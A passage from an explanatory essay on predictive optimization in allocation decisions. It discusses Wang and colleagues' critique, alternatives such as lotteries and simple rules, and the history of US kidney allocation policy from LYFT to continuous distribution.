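Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until their developers and the organisations that use them show how they avoid each flaw. They object that critics currently have to prove harm one system at a time. To shift that burden, they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They would demand more of a tool that helps decide who stays in jail than of one that chooses who sees travel advertisements. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative has other serious harms.

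The evidence that the flaws are universal is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For 34 of the 56 combinations of eight systems and seven flaws, the paper has only partial or circumstantial evidence, some of it from similar tools. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research. That explanation is plausible and supports putting the burden of proof on developers, who have the data, but it gives less support for assuming that the next system will have all seven flaws.

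#### What would replace the model

Without a predictive model, someone still has to decide who gets a place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that written rules tend to be crude and are seldom tested. Interest groups can also lobby to have their members added to a rule. In the 2019 care-management study, the patients who enrolled after doctors' review were about as ill as patients picked at random from those with the same scores would have been. Removing machine learning also does not correct a wrong target. The Camden programme selected patients using written criteria and no statistical model, and it still did not reduce their readmissions.

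Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas are often about as accurate as complex models, and that nothing prevents organisations from testing their rules. They cite a study in which a model with two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but the two-feature model also makes predictions.

They prefer broad categories, as in the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, when health workers were among the first eligible and older people came before younger ones. The public could understand these rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. The rules could also reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which a model of the risk of death would leave out. But age bands are themselves rough predictions of who is likely to die, and their main advantage is that anyone can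 see the assumptions behind them.

Another option is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the earlier example of 100 places for two groups of 100 patients, ranking by risk prevented either 2 events or 10, depending on which group the programme helped more. A lottery would prevent 6 on average either way. It therefore makes sense when a hospital knows nothing about who benefits, but is wasteful when the hospital has good evidence. A lottery would also produce such evidence, because comparing the patients who were selected with those who were not amounts to a randomised trial. Wang and colleagues note that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail, where people expect strictly equal treatment.

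Organisations can also help whole units, such as clinics or neighbourhoods, instead of selecting individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals is better only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. If most people in need live in a few districts, helping everyone there may reach them without individual scores.

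### Need, benefit, equal chances or cost

Some disputes about targets would continue even if every prediction were perfect. In an earlier example, a place in the programme would lower one patient's risk of admission from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. A hospital that prioritises the sickest would choose the first patient, while one that wants the greatest benefit would choose the second. A hospital that thinks both have an equal claim would toss a coin. One that mainly wants to save money would need to know what each admission would cost.

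Reasonable people defend all four goals. Choosing the second patient prevents more admissions, but a rule that always did so could leave the people in the worst position without help. A coin toss gives up some of that benefit but doesn't penalise anyone for being hard to treat. Saving money now may pay for more places later. Validation can't show which goal is right, because it tests a model against a target that has already been chosen. Wang and colleagues criticise predictive optimization for seeming to take the politics out of policy, when much of the politics lies in the choice of target.

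*Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in September 2012, describes how American transplant policy has pursued different goals for different organs. Livers went first to the patients most likely to die while waiting. The rule for lungs also considered who was likely to survive the first year after a transplant. Kidneys went mainly to those who had waited longest. Many people saw this as fair, but it often gave long-lasting kidneys to patients with only a few years to live and short-lived kidneys to young patients.

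### Eleven years to change kidney allocation

The network's board ordered a full review of the kidney rules in 2003. The first major proposal, life years from transplant (LYFT), was designed to get the most additional years of life from the available kidneys. Tech Policy Press' *Voices in the Code* describes an all-day meeting about it in February 2007, where surgeons, nurses, social workers and data scientists met with transplant recipients and living donors.

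LYFT met several objections. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so transplant centres said they could not keep everyone on their lists ready for surgery. Its predictions were also not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.68, according to Wang and colleagues. Another objection was that it favoured the young. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which reports on research by David Robinson, describes a patient with polycystic kidney disease whose healthy habits had kept their kidneys working for longer. The patient argued that a rule that put younger people first would penalise them for this.

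The committee then considered age matching, which would have given priority to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. In August 2011, it received feedback that this violated the Age Discrimination Act, and it dropped the idea after consulting lawyers. It also tried dividing patients and kidneys into five matching bands, but patients in some bands would have waited much longer than those in others.

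The 2012 proposal, a compromise, gave the 20% of adults with the longest predicted survival after a transplant priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The prediction used age, diabetes, time on dialysis and previous transplants, so age still mattered but there was no longer a fixed cutoff. Waiting time remained the main consideration for most other adults, while children, previous living donors and patients who were very hard to match had special priority. OPTN estimated that the changes would add 8,380 years of life annually. The British liver score, by contrast, ranks everyone on its main list by predicted benefit.

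By then the process had taken nine years and involved hundreds of people and more than 50 simulations. The new system took effect on 4 December 2014, according to Robinson's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild*. If the estimate was right, patients lost more than 8,000 years of life for each year of delay. But a quicker process might have led to age matching being adopted and then challenged in court.

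Participants in the public debate argued about age and race, but few paid attention to the boundaries of the territories within which organs were shared. Stanford HAI reports that waiting times could differ by a factor of 20 between territories. In 2017, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung sued over these boundaries. The organisation that runs the system later replaced them with circles around each donor's hospital.

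The goal for kidneys is also still under discussion. OPTN has been developing a composite score that combines ten attributes under five goals, much like the index Watson-Daniels and colleagues study. In 2021 the committee asked the public which values should come first, and it is also working with contracted researchers at MIT to develop evidence-based weights. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) records a public comment that the kidney score closely resembled LYFT. Lungs already have a composite score. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports a rise in lungs going to patients out of order that coincided with the score's introduction.
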